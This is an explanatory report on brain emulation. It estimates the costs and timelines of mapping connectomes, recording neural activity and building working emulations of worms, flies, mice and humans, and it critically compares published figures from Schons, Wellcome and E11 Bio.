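# The cost and timing of brain emulation, and whether more money would bring it sooner

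## What a brain emulation is and what its price can mean

A brain emulation is a computer model that produces a brain's outputs by reproducing the brain's internal workings, usually neuron by neuron. Neuroscientists mainly want one so they can run experiments that living tissue does not allow and test treatments for brain disease before giving them to patients. Some people also hope emulation will lead to AI systems built more like human minds, or to a way to preserve a particular person. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of people working directly on emulation at fewer than 500 worldwide. Nobody has yet emulated any animal's brain under a strict definition of the term. Cost estimates run from a few hundred thousand dollars to around a hundred billion, and much of that spread arises because the estimates are for different things.

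### Emulation and simulation

Zanichelli and colleagues take their definitions from a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. A simulation produces the same outputs as the original when given the same inputs and starting conditions, but it need not reproduce what goes on inside. An emulation produces the same outputs by implementing the same internal causal dynamics, at a chosen level of biophysical detail. A modeller might treat each neuron as a single unit, divide it into compartments, or model individual molecules.

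Their example is a language model trained on one person's diary. The model learns the statistical patterns of the text and can imitate the writer's style and opinions convincingly. If it is asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely invent one. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. The two differ because a diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain.

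An emulation can meet the definition without being a good one. Its faithfulness is measured separately, by how closely its predictions match the biological original. In *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, Maximilian Schons, the physician who led the 2025 report, uses a stricter working standard. It requires a verified wiring diagram of all neurons, varied cell types (including cells that are not neurons), connections that grow and disappear, neurons modelled in several compartments, interacting chemical signalling systems, millisecond timing and a virtual body. There is no official list of requirements. Each item needs its own data, so dropping one makes an emulation cheaper and achievable sooner.

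### The three kinds of work

Researchers first have to record what neurons do in a living brain. Implanted electrodes detect individual electrical pulses, or spikes, but typically from no more than about a thousand cells at a time, and inserting them damages tissue. The main alternative is calcium imaging, in which a microscope films neurons that have been genetically modified to glow when active. It has recorded about a million neurons in a mouse, at 1 to 30 frames a second, which is too slow to separate single spikes in many types of neuron. Modellers need these recordings to set the adjustable numbers in a model and later to test it. Zanichelli and colleagues found no experiment in any species that had recorded more than 90 per cent of the neurons individually and at the same time.

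Researchers map the wiring in dead tissue to produce a connectome, which is a complete map of the neurons and the connections between them. The mapping takes four steps.

In the first step, technicians fix the brain chemically, stain it with heavy metals and cut it into sections tens of nanometres thick. UKRI's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience* (September 2026) describes a variant used to map a male fruit fly. The team cut the fly's nervous system into 66 pieces, scanned the surface of each, shaved off a layer about one ten-thousandth the width of a human hair, and scanned again.

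Imaging usually means electron microscopy at roughly 10 nanometres per pixel, fine enough to show a single connection (a synapse). The fly project ran seven microscopes for a year, or seven microscope-years. Electron microscope images are greyscale and show little of a synapse's chemistry. Expansion microscopy swells the tissue in a gel so that ordinary light microscopes can resolve it, and it allows coloured labels for particular molecules.

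Software traces the neurons by aligning the pictures into a solid volume and following each neuron from layer to layer. It sometimes splits one neuron into fragments or merges two into one. Even a small error rate compounds over many layers. If the chance of a mistake at each layer is *p*, and mistakes are independent, the chance of following a branch correctly through *n* layers is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Mouse and human neurons can be longer than a millimetre. With layers 10 nanometres thick, a branch running straight through one millimetre of tissue crosses 100,000 layers, and at an error rate of 0.001 per cent per layer, the software would trace it correctly only about 37 per cent of the time.

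People therefore proofread the tracings, checking them and correcting errors. A fruit fly neuron takes 20 to 30 minutes, and a complex mouse neuron can take 40 hours or more. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) reports that the first complete map of an adult fly's brain took 33 person-years of proofreading. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is a little under half an hour per neuron.

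The remaining work is to fit a computer model to the recordings and the map. In the simplest models, a neuron is a point that adds up its inputs and fires when the total crosses a threshold. The connectome supplies a table *A*, in which the entry *A*ᵢⱼ is the number of synapses from neuron *j* to neuron *i*, with a minus sign if the connection is inhibitory. In the fly model that Philip Shiu and colleagues published in 2024, the strength of every connection is *c* × *A*ᵢⱼ, where *c* is a single constant for the whole brain that they found by trial and error. They also gave every neuron the same threshold and delay. They had to simplify because, as Mineault explains, a connectome doesn't include the true strength of each synapse, its delay or the electrical properties of each cell. Even with a finished map, much of the other information an emulation needs has to come from living animals or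 from guesswork.

### What exists for each species

The table gives the position in late 2026, drawing on Zanichelli and colleagues, Schons and the Allen Institute, a non-profit research centre in Seattle.

| Animal | Neurons | Most recorded at once, cell by cell | Wiring mapped | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | about 300 | about half | about ten individuals | whole nervous system with a virtual body; basic crawling |
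| Fruit fly | about 140,000 (brain) | about 1% | whole brain and nerve cord | nearly the whole brain, with simplified neurons; feeding and grooming |
| Mouse | about 70 million | 1–2% | 1 mm³ of visual cortex, about 0.2% of the brain, mostly not proofread | parts of visual cortex, up to 230,000 neurons |
| Human | about 86 billion | close to 0% | 1 mm³ of cortex, about a millionth of the brain, almost none of it proofread | all 86 billion neurons, with estimated wiring |

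Sceptics usually cite the worm. Biologists published its wiring in 1986, but nobody has yet built a convincing digital worm. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, attributes this largely to missing recordings. A crawling worm's head swings nearly twice its own diameter every second, its body coils into shapes that tracking software cannot follow, and the best recordings cover half the neurons for only minutes. This explanation is fair but partial, and it also means that a complete map of a very small nervous system was not enough. The larval zebrafish, with about 100,000 neurons and a transparent body, is easier to film. Researchers have recorded 70 to 80 per cent of its neurons, at about one frame a second, and are still proofreading the wiring of the same fish.

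Fruit fly mapping has moved quickly. In June 2026, teams led from Harvard and Princeton published a map of the fly's brain and nerve cord (its equivalent of a spinal cord), which SciTechDaily covered in *Scientists Mapped Every Neuron in a Fruit Fly*. A map of the male fly's central nervous system followed in a journal in September. HHMI Janelia had announced it eleven months earlier in *Researchers reveal connectome of the male fruit fly central nervous system* (2025). The male map contains 166,700 neurons and 124 million connections. Its neuron count exceeds the usual 140,000 because it includes the nerve cord. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) calls it the largest brain map to date.

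Models of the fly have advanced less than the maps. When Shiu's team stimulated their model's sugar-sensing neurons, the resulting activity matched recordings from real flies reasonably well, but they kept most of the virtual brain silent so that it would not interfere. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems claimed the first full fly emulation in a virtual body. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* pointed out that the brain model was based on Shiu's and that the company had not released the new part, the link to the body. After the male map came out, hobbyists posted videos of virtual flies playing computer games. Mineault wrote that "we have not uploaded flies" after looking into those whose code he could find. He concluded that most did not run a full loop from sensation to movement.

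For mice and humans, by contrast, the models are far larger than the maps they are based on. A team at Fudan University in Shanghai has run a model with as many neurons as a human brain, 86 billion, but it extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan of one team member, which was much too coarse to show single cells. Because the model lacks the brain's actual connections, it falls well short of an emulation as defined above.

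### Four different prices

The price of a connectome covers tissue preparation, imaging, tracing, proofreading and data storage. It normally doesn't cover recordings of brain activity or a model. A data set that combines a connectome with activity recordings from the same animal costs considerably more.

The price of a first working emulation covers everything needed to get one model to run and pass some test: recordings, usually several connectomes, modelling, a virtual body and research into which biological details matter. This can be far more than the price of a map. In Schons's budget for an insect-sized emulation, a single connectome is about a hundredth of the total.

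"A further copy" can mean a duplicate of the finished software, which costs little beyond storage and a machine to run it on, or an emulation of another brain, which needs new tissue, imaging and checking. Anyone quoting a marginal cost, the price of one more copy, should say which they mean.

The last price is that of an hour of running time, which depends on computer hardware and on how detailed the model is. The Fudan team used 14,012 GPUs (chips built for parallel calculation) and took about ten hours to simulate five minutes of brain activity. At that rate, an hour of brain activity takes about 120 hours on the whole machine, or about 1.7 million GPU-hours. This cost continues for as long as the emulation runs, regardless of how much the map cost.

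In one passage, Schons's guide gives two seemingly conflicting costs for a mouse connectome, $200–300 million and $50–75 million. Both assume that software takes over nearly all the proofreading. The higher figure is for the first connectome and includes the microscopes and other equipment, while the lower is for one more mouse brain once the equipment is in place. If equipment costs *F* and each brain costs *m*, then *n* brains cost *F* + *nm* in total. With $200 million for *F* and $60 million for *m*, both within Schons's ranges, the first map costs $260 million, the second costs $60 million, and five maps average $100 million each. Any of these three figures could correctly be called "the cost of mapping a mouse brain".

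### Whose brain, and on what conditions

A generic emulation pools data from many brains and behaves like a typical member of the species, while an individual emulation preserves the memories and character of one particular animal or person. Schons expects the first emulations to be generic, since no single brain will yield enough data, and he states that his estimates for human emulation do not cover a specific individual. His figures therefore can't be used to estimate the price of "uploading" somebody. Nobody knows how much biological detail that would take, but it would at least require a map of that person's own brain, which present mapping methods destroy. Filling gaps in the data from other people's brains would lose some of what made the emulation individual. The cost of each further emulation also differs, because a generic one can be duplicated as a file, whereas each new person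 would need a new map.

Schons's date for a human emulation is conditional on an insect-sized or larval-fish emulation succeeding first and on generous funding for the intermediate steps. An unconditional forecast has to multiply the chance of an emulation under those conditions by the chance that they are met. For example, if there is an even chance that the money arrives, an even chance of an emulation by a given year if it does, and no chance otherwise, the unconditional chance is one in four.

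People also tend to leave out a forecast's conditions when they repeat it. In the guide, Schons writes that an insect-sized emulation could be ready in three to eight years with an investment of $100 million or more. In May 2026 the Allen Institute, whose researcher Anton Arkhipov co-authored the 2025 report, gave the same range for the zebrafish and the fruit fly but left out the investment condition.

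## The cost of mapping a brain's wiring

An estimate of a connectome's cost starts with the brain's volume and ends with the hours people spend correcting the tracings. Readers can work out each step by hand and see where the published prices agree. Nobody has mapped a whole mammalian brain, so every price for a mouse or human map is a projection.

### From tissue to microscope-years

A fruit fly's brain has a volume of 0.0175 cubic millimetres, a mouse's around 500 and a human's around 1.2 million, according to *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (2024).

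The next input is resolution, which sets the size of the small cubes (voxels) that make up the image. A volume of *V* cubic millimetres, imaged with voxels *r* nanometres on a side, contains *V* × (10⁶/*r*)³ voxels. Because *r* is cubed, imaging at 15 nanometres instead of the usual 10 would cut the number of voxels by a factor of 3.4.

The image resolution needed depends on what a brain stores and where. *Electron Imaging Technology for Whole Brain Neural Circuit Mapping* (Hayworth, 2012) argues that a mind's unique features lie mainly in the pattern of its synaptic connections, with enough redundancy for a copy to work. If that is right, tracing the connections is enough. If an emulation also needs data on the chemistry of each synapse, the same tissue will need more staining and imaging.

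At a resolution of 10 nanometres, a mouse brain contains 5 × 10¹⁷ voxels. At one byte each, that is 500 petabytes, the same figure that Schons quotes from a 2023 report by Wellcome, a British charity that funds health research. Under the Wellcome plan, 20 electron microscopes would run continuously for about five years, or 100 microscope-years, and each would scan about 160 million voxels per second. The fastest instruments, which sweep many beams across the tissue at once, sustain between 100 and 200 million voxels per second. At 200 million, the scan would take 80 microscope-years. The scan is still only a plan, although some online accounts describe it as already done.

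The table applies the same resolution and speed to all three species.

| | Fruit fly | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain volume | 0.0175 mm³ | 500 mm³ | 1,200,000 mm³ |
| Voxels at 10 nm | 1.75 × 10¹³ | 5 × 10¹⁷ | 1.2 × 10²¹ |
| Raw data at one byte per voxel | 17.5 terabytes | 500 petabytes | 1.2 million petabytes |
| Imaging time at 160 million voxels a second | about 30 hours | 100 microscope-years | 240,000 microscope-years |
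| Tissue per neuron | 125 µm³ | 7,100 µm³ | 14,000 µm³ |

The fly column shows how much depends on the assumed speed. The team that mapped the male fly needed seven microscope-years, although that included the nerve cord. Fly neurons are much thinner than mouse neurons and need more precise imaging, and the team used a slower method. The mouse plan therefore relies on machines that image tissue hundreds of times faster than those used for the largest map so far.

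### Early estimates

One of the earliest forecasts came from Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist then at Xerox. In *Large Scale Analysis of Neural Structures* (1989), he wrote that a complete analysis of the connections in something as large as a human brain was "only a few decades away". He expected progress to come from automatic image analysis, cheaper computing, better light and electron microscopes and possibly new stains. Thirty-seven years later, researchers have imaged about a millionth of a human brain at that level of detail, though all the technologies he listed have helped to bring the price down.

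By 2014 researchers had priced three ways of mapping a whole mouse brain:

- Electron microscopes with parallel beams could take the pictures for less than $100 million. The total was hard to estimate, because it depended on how far better software or large numbers of volunteers could reduce the cost of tracing.
- Light microscopes could read a combination of molecular markers at each synapse and so identify the two cells that met there, without anyone tracing the branches between them. This might cost less than $10 million.
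- Neurons could exchange genetic barcodes across their synapses, and a sequencing machine could then read the pairs in bulk without any imaging. This might cost between $100,000 and $1 million.

Nobody has produced a mouse connectome with any of these methods. The least developed methods had the lowest cost estimates. The estimate for electron microscopy, the only proven method, has risen, and Wellcome's figure for imaging nine years later was at least twice as high. The 2014 warning about tracing has proved much more accurate than the cost estimates.

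### The Wellcome estimate

Most current figures for the mouse come from Wellcome's *Scaling up connectomics*, which drew on the opinions of 50 experts, according to BlueSci's *Mental Maps*. Schons summarises the Wellcome report's estimates as $200–300 million for imaging and another $7–21 billion for proofreading.

A fuller breakdown comes from E11 Bio, a non-profit research organisation that is developing a rival method. Payne (2024), in *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains*, adapted these figures from the report:

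| Stage | Duration | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Imaging | 5 years | $300 million |
| Aligning the images and tracing neurons by software | 2 years | $800 million |
| Proofreading | 7–15 years | $7–21 billion |

Summaries that mention only imaging and proofreading leave out the stage in the middle row, which costs more than twice as much as imaging. All three stages together cost roughly $8–22 billion. Payne also gives a yearly proofreading cost of $2 billion, but over 7 to 15 years that would come to $14–30 billion, which does not match his own total. The $7–21 billion range is safer because Schons also reports it.

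The work would take 14 to 22 years if each stage waited for the one before. Schons gives "up to 17 years", which is possible at the slow end only if the stages overlap, for example if proofreaders start while the microscopes are still running. Wellcome recommends a whole mouse connectome as a goal for the next 10 to 15 years, alongside investment to reduce the proofreading. This is a target rather than an estimate of how long the job would take with 2023 methods. Asimov Press' *Barcoding Brains* simplified the estimate to about 15 years and $10 billion.

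Wellcome estimates that proofreading would take around 100,000 person-years. A total cost of $7–21 billion works out to $70,000–210,000 per person-year, which is plausible for trained staff and their overheads. Finishing in 7 years would take about 14,300 full-time proofreaders, and finishing in 15 years would take about 6,700.

The estimate of 100,000 person-years of proofreading is less certain. At 2,000 hours a year, it allows just under three hours for each of the mouse's 70 million neurons. If every neuron took the 40 hours that a complex one can need, the total would be 1.4 million person-years. Many mouse neurons are small cells in the cerebellum, so the average should be well below 40 hours, but nobody has proofread enough of a mouse brain to know it.

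Wellcome's figure can also be checked against the fly brain, which took 33 person-years. A mouse brain would take 16,500 person-years if the work scales with the number of neurons, which is 500 times as high, or more than 900,000 if it scales with the amount of tissue, which is about 28,600 times as large. Wellcome's figure falls between these two estimates, but they are so far apart that the uncertainty is wider than the threefold price range suggests.

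Payne estimates that storing the raw images of one mouse brain in the cloud would cost more than $1 billion. Cloud storage costs about $20 per terabyte per month, so storing 500 petabytes would cost $120 million a year, and $1 billion would cover a little over eight years. He proposes compressing the images as they come off the microscopes, which would avoid much of this cost but make it harder to retrace a neuron from the original images.

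### What has reduced the estimate

In May 2025 Google Research released PATHFINDER, software that traces neurons and checks the results. Its developers trained a neural network on thousands of reconstructions that people had verified, so that it learned the typical branching patterns, curves and proportions of neurons. Before joining two fragments, the software uses this network to score how much the result would look like a neuron, and it rejects implausible joins that a person would previously have had to find. Schons reports that this reduces human proofreading by a factor of about 80.

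If the same reduction held for a whole mouse brain, Wellcome's $7–21 billion would fall to about $90–260 million. The tool's speed suggests a higher cost. According to Schons, proofreading with it covers 67,200 cubic microns of tissue per hour, so 500 cubic millimetres would take 7.4 million hours, or about 3,700 person-years. If these are hours of human work, which his wording leaves open, they would cost $260–780 million at the rates above. On either calculation, proofreading would still cost about as much as taking the pictures, or more.

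Expansion microscopy reduces the cost of imaging by swelling the tissue so that light microscopes can resolve finer detail. Light microscopes cannot separate objects closer than about 200 nanometres, but expanding the tissue to twenty times its length lowers the effective limit to 10 nanometres, which is comparable to electron microscopy. The volume grows 8,000-fold, so a mouse brain of half a millilitre becomes about four litres of gel. Payne expects light-sheet microscopes, which illuminate one thin layer of the gel at a time, to match electron microscopes in resolution and speed at a tenth of the cost.

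E11 Bio's PRISM system combines expansion with protein barcodes. Scientists use genetic methods to make each neuron produce a random combination of marker proteins. They stain for each protein in turn and photograph the tissue, which gives each neuron its own pattern of colours. When a thin branch disappears in one part of the image and reappears in another, software can match the two pieces by their pattern instead of guessing from their shape.

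The pilot study used 18 proteins, each either present or absent in a neuron, which gives 2¹⁸, or 262,144, possible barcodes. If all were equally common, about 270 neurons in a mouse brain would share each one. Neurons can share a barcode as long as their branches don't come close to each other. However, long-range branches pass many other neurons, and Payne plans to increase the number of barcodes to millions or billions. Extra proteins require extra rounds of staining and imaging, which offset some of the savings.

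In early results, tracing errors appear to have fallen about fivefold, which is useful but would still leave a great deal for people to check. Payne expects some errors will always get past the software, and asks for better tools for human proofreaders.

### Can $100 million pay for a mouse map?

Near the start of his 2026 essay, Schons writes that these advances provide a path to mapping the full mouse brain in about five years for $100 million. Later, he puts the first mouse connectome in the "low hundreds of millions" of dollars and each further one in the tens of millions, in line with his guide. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a summary published with the longer report, lists a first mouse connectome among projects costing $100 million or more. The $100 million in Schons's opening claim is therefore less than his other estimates for a first connectome and more than his estimates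 for each further one.

Reaching that price would require the savings Payne predicts. Imaging at a tenth of the Wellcome price would cost $30 million. He expects automatic tracing to become 10 to 100 times cheaper, cutting its cost to between $8 million and $80 million. Together these come to roughly $40–110 million, which leaves little or nothing for storage, development or people. If 1 per cent of the proofreading in the Wellcome estimate remained, it would add $70–210 million. The price is therefore very sensitive to the last few errors, which are also likely to be the hardest to remove.

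Electron microscopy with PATHFINDER would cost more, about $300–640 million in total. That assumes imaging at $200–300 million, the same cheaper automatic tracing, and an 80-fold cut in proofreading. If the tracing software stayed as expensive as Wellcome expected, the total would be over $1 billion. PATHFINDER works on greyscale electron microscope images while barcodes need coloured light, so at present they are alternative ways to make the same map, and their savings can't be multiplied together.

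On this evidence, $100 million is a target for a method nobody has yet used on a large volume of tissue. A more reasonable central estimate for a first map is in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, provided software takes over nearly all the proofreading.

Payne also predicted, in December 2024, that the map would take five years, which would mean finishing by the end of 2029. If Schons's five years start from his essay, the date has moved to 2031. Payne planned to increase the imaged volume about tenfold each year. Five such increases multiply the volume by 100,000, so the starting volume would have to be about 0.005 cubic millimetres.

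In the largest mouse project so far, more than 150 researchers spent seven years mapping one cubic millimetre of brain, according to the Science Museum's *The most complete map of a brain is unveiled today*, and the proofreading is still unfinished. A whole mouse brain has 500 times the volume. Mapping it would not take 500 times as long, because the researchers spent part of those seven years inventing methods that later projects can reuse, as the neuroscientist Davi Bock told The New York Times (2025).

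Several groups are now working on larger pieces. Google Research and its partners are mapping a small part of the mouse brain to test whether their methods could extend to the rest. Researchers in Cambridge have a grant to work from the first vertebrate connectomes towards one of the mouse, according to Wellcome's *Scaling up connectomics at the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology* (2024). The US National Institutes of Health funds the main American effort through a programme that Congress has cut.

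### The trend in cost per neuron

Forecasters often point to the falling cost of mapping each neuron. The original worm connectome of 1986 cost about $16,500 per neuron, and Zanichelli and colleagues put recent larval zebrafish projects at roughly $100 per neuron. That 165-fold fall over about 38 years amounts to 7.4 halvings, or one roughly every five years.

Schons puts the cost of proofreading alone at about $1,000 per mouse neuron, and calculates that mapping a mouse brain for $1 billion would require a total cost of around $10 per neuron. That hundredfold reduction is 6.6 halvings, which would take about 34 years at the historical rate, until around 2060. Mapping a human brain for the same $1 billion would require a cost of one cent per neuron, which is another ten halvings, or about half a century more.

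The starting price of $1,000 per neuron is uncertain. At that price, proofreading 70 million neurons would cost $70 billion, several times more than Wellcome expected. Wellcome's range works out to $100–300 per neuron, and from there the same trend would reach $10 in 17 to 25 years.

Forecasts of earlier dates assume that the cost will fall faster than it has in the past. A chart in *State of Brain Emulation 2025* shows it falling to about $1 per neuron by 2030, which would require it to drop by more than half every year. That could happen, because past costs were largely wages and software that replaced most of the proofreaders could reduce them suddenly. But the historical trend points to a much later date, so the argument for an early mouse map has to rest on evidence about the software.

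The trend also compares very different animals. Mapping the worm's 302 neurons, mostly by hand, took more than ten years and cost about $5 million, or $16,500 per neuron. Mapping a larval zebrafish's 100,000 neurons costs about $10 million, or $100 per neuron. Better technology explains some of the fall in cost per neuron, but some of it comes from spreading a project's setup cost over several hundred times as many neurons.

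Mouse neurons are also much larger. Each one accounts for about 57 times as much brain tissue as a fly neuron, based on the figures in the table above. A single pyramidal cell in the mouse cortex, measured from branch tip to branch tip, is about as long as the whole fly brain (Simons Foundation, 2021). Longer branches give the software more places to make a mistake. Researchers also have to work out new ways to stain, cut and scan mammalian tissue.

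Even the size ratio between mouse and fly brains is uncertain. Payne makes the mouse brain about 6,500 times larger than the fly's, *State of Brain Emulation 2025* gives 10,000 times, and *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* gives 28,571. Mouse budgets scaled up from a fly budget by volume can therefore differ by a factor of four from this ratio alone.

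### The price of a human map

Schons estimates the cost of a human connectome by multiplying the mouse figures by 1,000, which gives about $100 billion for the first map and tens of billions for each one after it, at current prices for microscopes and storage. The $100 billion figure is based on a cost of $100 million for the first mouse map, but his guide puts that cost at $200–300 million, which would give $200–300 billion. A human brain has 2,400 times the volume of a mouse brain, so scaling the guide's figures by volume would raise the total to $480–720 billion.

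Estimating the cost from the number of microscopes needed gives a figure similar to Schons's. At 200 million voxels a second, electron microscopes would need about 190,000 microscope-years to image a human brain. If each machine lasts four years, that means around 48,000 machines. At $1 million each, plus the same again for maintenance, they would cost a little under $100 billion. But suitable microscopes cost anywhere from $500,000 to $10 million, so the same calculation can give $50 billion or nearly $1 trillion, and the agreement with Schons's figure is partly a coincidence.

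Expansion microscopy can bring the estimate down to about $4 billion, but only if we assume that imaging becomes much faster. The most advanced method has imaged 0.001 cubic millimetres of brain in 6.5 hours on a standard light microscope. That is 1.35 cubic millimetres per microscope-year, or about 890,000 microscope-years for a human brain. Existing light-sheet microscopes record voxels 56 times as quickly, but not yet at the resolution needed to trace every neuron. If engineers could combine that speed with the first method's better tissue preparation, the total would fall to 16,000 microscope-years. Finishing in a year would then take 16,000 microscopes, which would cost $4 billion at $250,000 each.

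| Route to a human map | Microscope-years | Cost | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling up from the mouse (Schons) | not given | about $100 billion | a $100 million mouse map, multiplied by 1,000 |
| Electron microscopy | 190,000 | about $100 billion | $1 million machines that last four years, plus equal maintenance |
| Expansion microscopy at the speed already shown | 890,000 | about $220 billion | $250,000 machines, each used for one year |
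| Expansion microscopy, optimised | 16,000 | about $4 billion | the same machines, 56 times faster with no loss of resolution |

The last two rows count the full price of a microscope in a single year of use, while the electron microscopy row spreads it over four. If the price were spread over four years for both methods, equipment for expansion microscopy at its present speed would cost about $56 billion, roughly the same as the $48 billion for electron microscopes before maintenance. Nearly all the advantage of the $4 billion estimate comes from the assumed 56-fold increase in speed, which nobody has yet achieved at the necessary resolution.

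The equipment totals also exclude data storage. Keeping 1.2 million petabytes of raw images in the cloud would cost about $290 billion a year at present prices. Compressing the images a hundredfold would reduce this to about $3 billion a year, close to the price of the optimised microscopes. The Allen Institute considers electron microscopy of the whole mouse brain feasible, but says the amount of data rules it out for an entire human brain. Its project on human brains uses a lower resolution and aims to trace only the larger nerve fibres, so it would not produce a connectome.

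These totals also exclude proofreading. Experts checking a cubic millimetre of human cortex spent more than 3.5 hours on each neuron. At that rate, proofreading a human brain's 86 billion neurons would take about 300 billion hours. At PATHFINDER's reported speed, it would still take around 18 billion hours, or nine million person-years, and cost more than $600 billion even at the lower of the two pay rates above. To keep the cost within $4 billion, people could spend no more than about five seconds on each neuron.

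## The cost of building and running a working emulation

A finished connectome would give modellers the layout of a brain but few of the numbers they need to simulate it. Collecting those numbers is a separate expense, and nobody yet knows how to collect them all for a mammal.

### What a wiring map leaves out

Each neuron in a model is an equation with adjustable settings, or parameters, such as how quickly the cell recovers after firing and how strongly each synapse affects it. Schons estimates that even a simple model neuron with a few synapses has hundreds of parameters, while detailed ones often have millions. At 10,000 parameters per neuron, a model of a mouse brain would need 700 billion and a model of a human brain 860 trillion.

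Modellers can estimate some of these from structure. Zanichelli and colleagues cite experiments on slices of mouse cortex in which the size of a synapse reliably predicted its strength. They also report that the 2024 fly model, which had only one fitted constant, got 91 per cent of 164 experimental predictions right. Wiring evidently carries a lot of information, at least about feeding and grooming, the two well-studied behaviours on which the model was mainly tested.

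Modellers can also adjust the parameters until the model's activity matches recordings from a living brain, but many different sets of parameters can produce the same activity. Suppose neurons A and B always fire together, just before neuron C. Recordings can't show whether A, B or both make C fire, but stimulating A and B separately can. Biologists can do this with optogenetics, which means genetically modifying neurons so that light switches them on or off. An emulation therefore needs experiments that interfere with the brain as well as recordings of its normal activity.

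Neurons also release chemicals such as dopamine and serotonin, which change how whole groups of cells respond. Researchers can track these chemicals with fluorescent sensors, but have validated sensors for only 12 to 15 of the hundreds known. The fly model treated dopamine and serotonin neurons as ordinary excitatory cells.

The connections also change with experience. Some changes fade within seconds, others last for hours or days, and over days or weeks neurons grow new synapses and lose old ones. Under one common rule, a synapse strengthens if the sending neuron fires a few tens of milliseconds before the receiving one, and weakens if the order is reversed. This rule doesn't capture the effects of rapid bursts of firing, and nobody knows whether the more elaborate versions hold in an animal going about its normal life. Synapse-level mapping needs dead tissue, so each sample shows only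 one moment. A model that leaves out the rules for long-term changes can respond to events but can't form lasting memories.

### What researchers can record in a mammal

The million-neuron recordings in mice run at about 20 frames a second, which gives about 20 million measurements per second. Schons's target is 200 measurements per second from every neuron, or 14 billion per second for a mouse and 17.2 trillion for a human. Those totals are 700 and 860,000 times what present methods achieve.

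In the 1980s, electrodes could sample about five cells 200 times a second. The total sampling rate has since risen 20,000-fold, doubling about every 2.8 years. At that pace, it would be high enough to cover a whole mouse brain in about 27 years. But brain tissue scatters light, which limits how deep a microscope can see, and every added electrode damages more tissue. Zanichelli and colleagues expect whole-brain recording of single cells in mammals to remain extremely difficult for the foreseeable future. In humans, researchers can record single neurons only in very small areas, in patients undergoing treatment.

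Existing data would not fill the gap. Public archives hold about 3.3 million neuron-hours of single-neuron recordings from animals, which is less than three minutes for each neuron in one mouse brain. Some experts guess that less than 5 per cent of all neuroscience data is public. If so, all the recordings ever made might come to about an hour per neuron.

A 2026 review in *Nature Reviews Electrical Engineering*, "Building digital twin brains at the limits of measurement", starts from this shortage. A digital twin brain is a model of one particular person's brain that researchers keep updating with new measurements. According to the University of Warwick's *How close are we to building a digital copy*, the review proposes a "measurement-defined emulation scale". On this scale, how faithful a model can be depends on the resolution and completeness of its data and on how often researchers can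 update them, rather than on the number of neurons.

According to the review, a synapse-level map of a whole human brain is far beyond what is technically or economically feasible today. It recommends combining electron microscopy of small regions, statistical maps of cell types and circuits, and an MRI scan of the whole brain. This would cost much less than mapping every synapse. But most of the wiring would be based on statistics rather than on the person's own brain, so the result would not meet the strict standard for an emulation.

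Zanichelli and colleagues propose a different solution. Researchers would collect complete maps, recordings and data from stimulation experiments in worms, fish and flies, and use them to learn how a neuron's structure and chemistry predict its behaviour. They could then apply this to a mammal whose wiring was mapped but whose activity was mostly unrecorded. Schons calls this approach speculative and underexplored. He suggests studies costing tens of millions of dollars to find out how much data a mammal would need.

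### The price of the missing data

The best guide to the cost of activity data is a project that is recording neural activity in a larval zebrafish and mapping the same fish's brain. It has cost more than $10 million since 2019 and took hundreds of attempts to record 70,000 neurons in one fish. Recording and mapping together have therefore cost at least $140 per neuron. At that rate, a mouse would cost about $10 billion, ten times what Schons allows for a complete mouse emulation. Repeating the fish experiment should be much cheaper now that the team has worked out the methods. Even so, the comparison shows that his mouse budget depends heavily on predicting activity from structure rather than recording it.

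The cost of learning how connections change is even less certain. A rough calculation posted on an online forum in 2026 assumes that technicians grow neurons from stem cells for one to three months, stimulate them in a controlled way and preserve them at a chosen moment. They then use a microscope to read the molecular state of the cells. Each measurement would cost $30–100, and the total would depend on how many the researchers needed:

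| Measurements | Approximate total cost |
|---|---|
| 1 million | $100 million |
| 10 million | $0.5–1 billion |
| 100 million | $5–10 billion |

An AI model wrote most of the appendices that contain these figures, and no laboratory has run such a programme. A million measurements might be enough if researchers can study each type of neuron separately, but even 100 million might be too few if the rules depend heavily on neighbouring cells and the surrounding chemistry. Neurons grown in a dish may also behave differently from those in a brain, in which case even a very large data set could give the wrong rules.

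Most of this cost would apply only to the first emulation, because the same rules should apply to many brains. An individual emulation might still need further experiments, since genetic differences between people affect how they learn.

### Schons's estimates for an insect, a mouse and a human

Schons gives a cost and a date for the first emulation at each of three brain sizes, and calls the mouse and human figures optimistic. He based the insect and fish dates on dozens of conversations with experts and on guesses from technological trends.

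| First emulation of | Cost | Date | Condition | Possible overrun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An insect or larval fish | about $100 million | 2029–2034 (three to eight years from 2026) | the money is available and some key methods improve | none given |
| A mouse | about $1 billion | 2030s | the insect or fish emulation succeeds | ten times the cost, ten years later |
| A human | tens of billions of dollars | late 2040s | the insect or fish emulation succeeds | ten times the cost, 20 to 50 years later |

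With the full overruns, the mouse emulation would cost $10 billion and arrive in the 2040s. The human emulation would cost hundreds of billions and arrive between the late 2060s and the late 2090s. Schons gives no matching allowance for lower costs or earlier dates, so his main figures are close to a best case.

The $100 million for the smallest emulation would pay for recordings and connectomes from several insects or fish, labels for important molecules, and research into how connections change and into cells other than neurons. Its main purpose would be to find out which biological details an emulation needs, which could considerably change the cost of later emulations. Schons mentions that modellers might need hundreds of different molecular labels to predict a neuron's activity. If so, a mouse emulation would cost far more than $1 billion.

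The estimates also depend on what counts as success. Schons estimates the cost of the first "convincing" mouse emulation, but researchers have no agreed test for one. The most developed test, ZAPBench, measures how well a model predicts 30 seconds of a larval zebrafish's brain activity from the previous 10 seconds. Other researchers have proposed testing whether a virtual animal behaves like a real one in unfamiliar surroundings. A model could pass one test and fail the other. An easier test would make the first emulation cheaper and bring its date forward.

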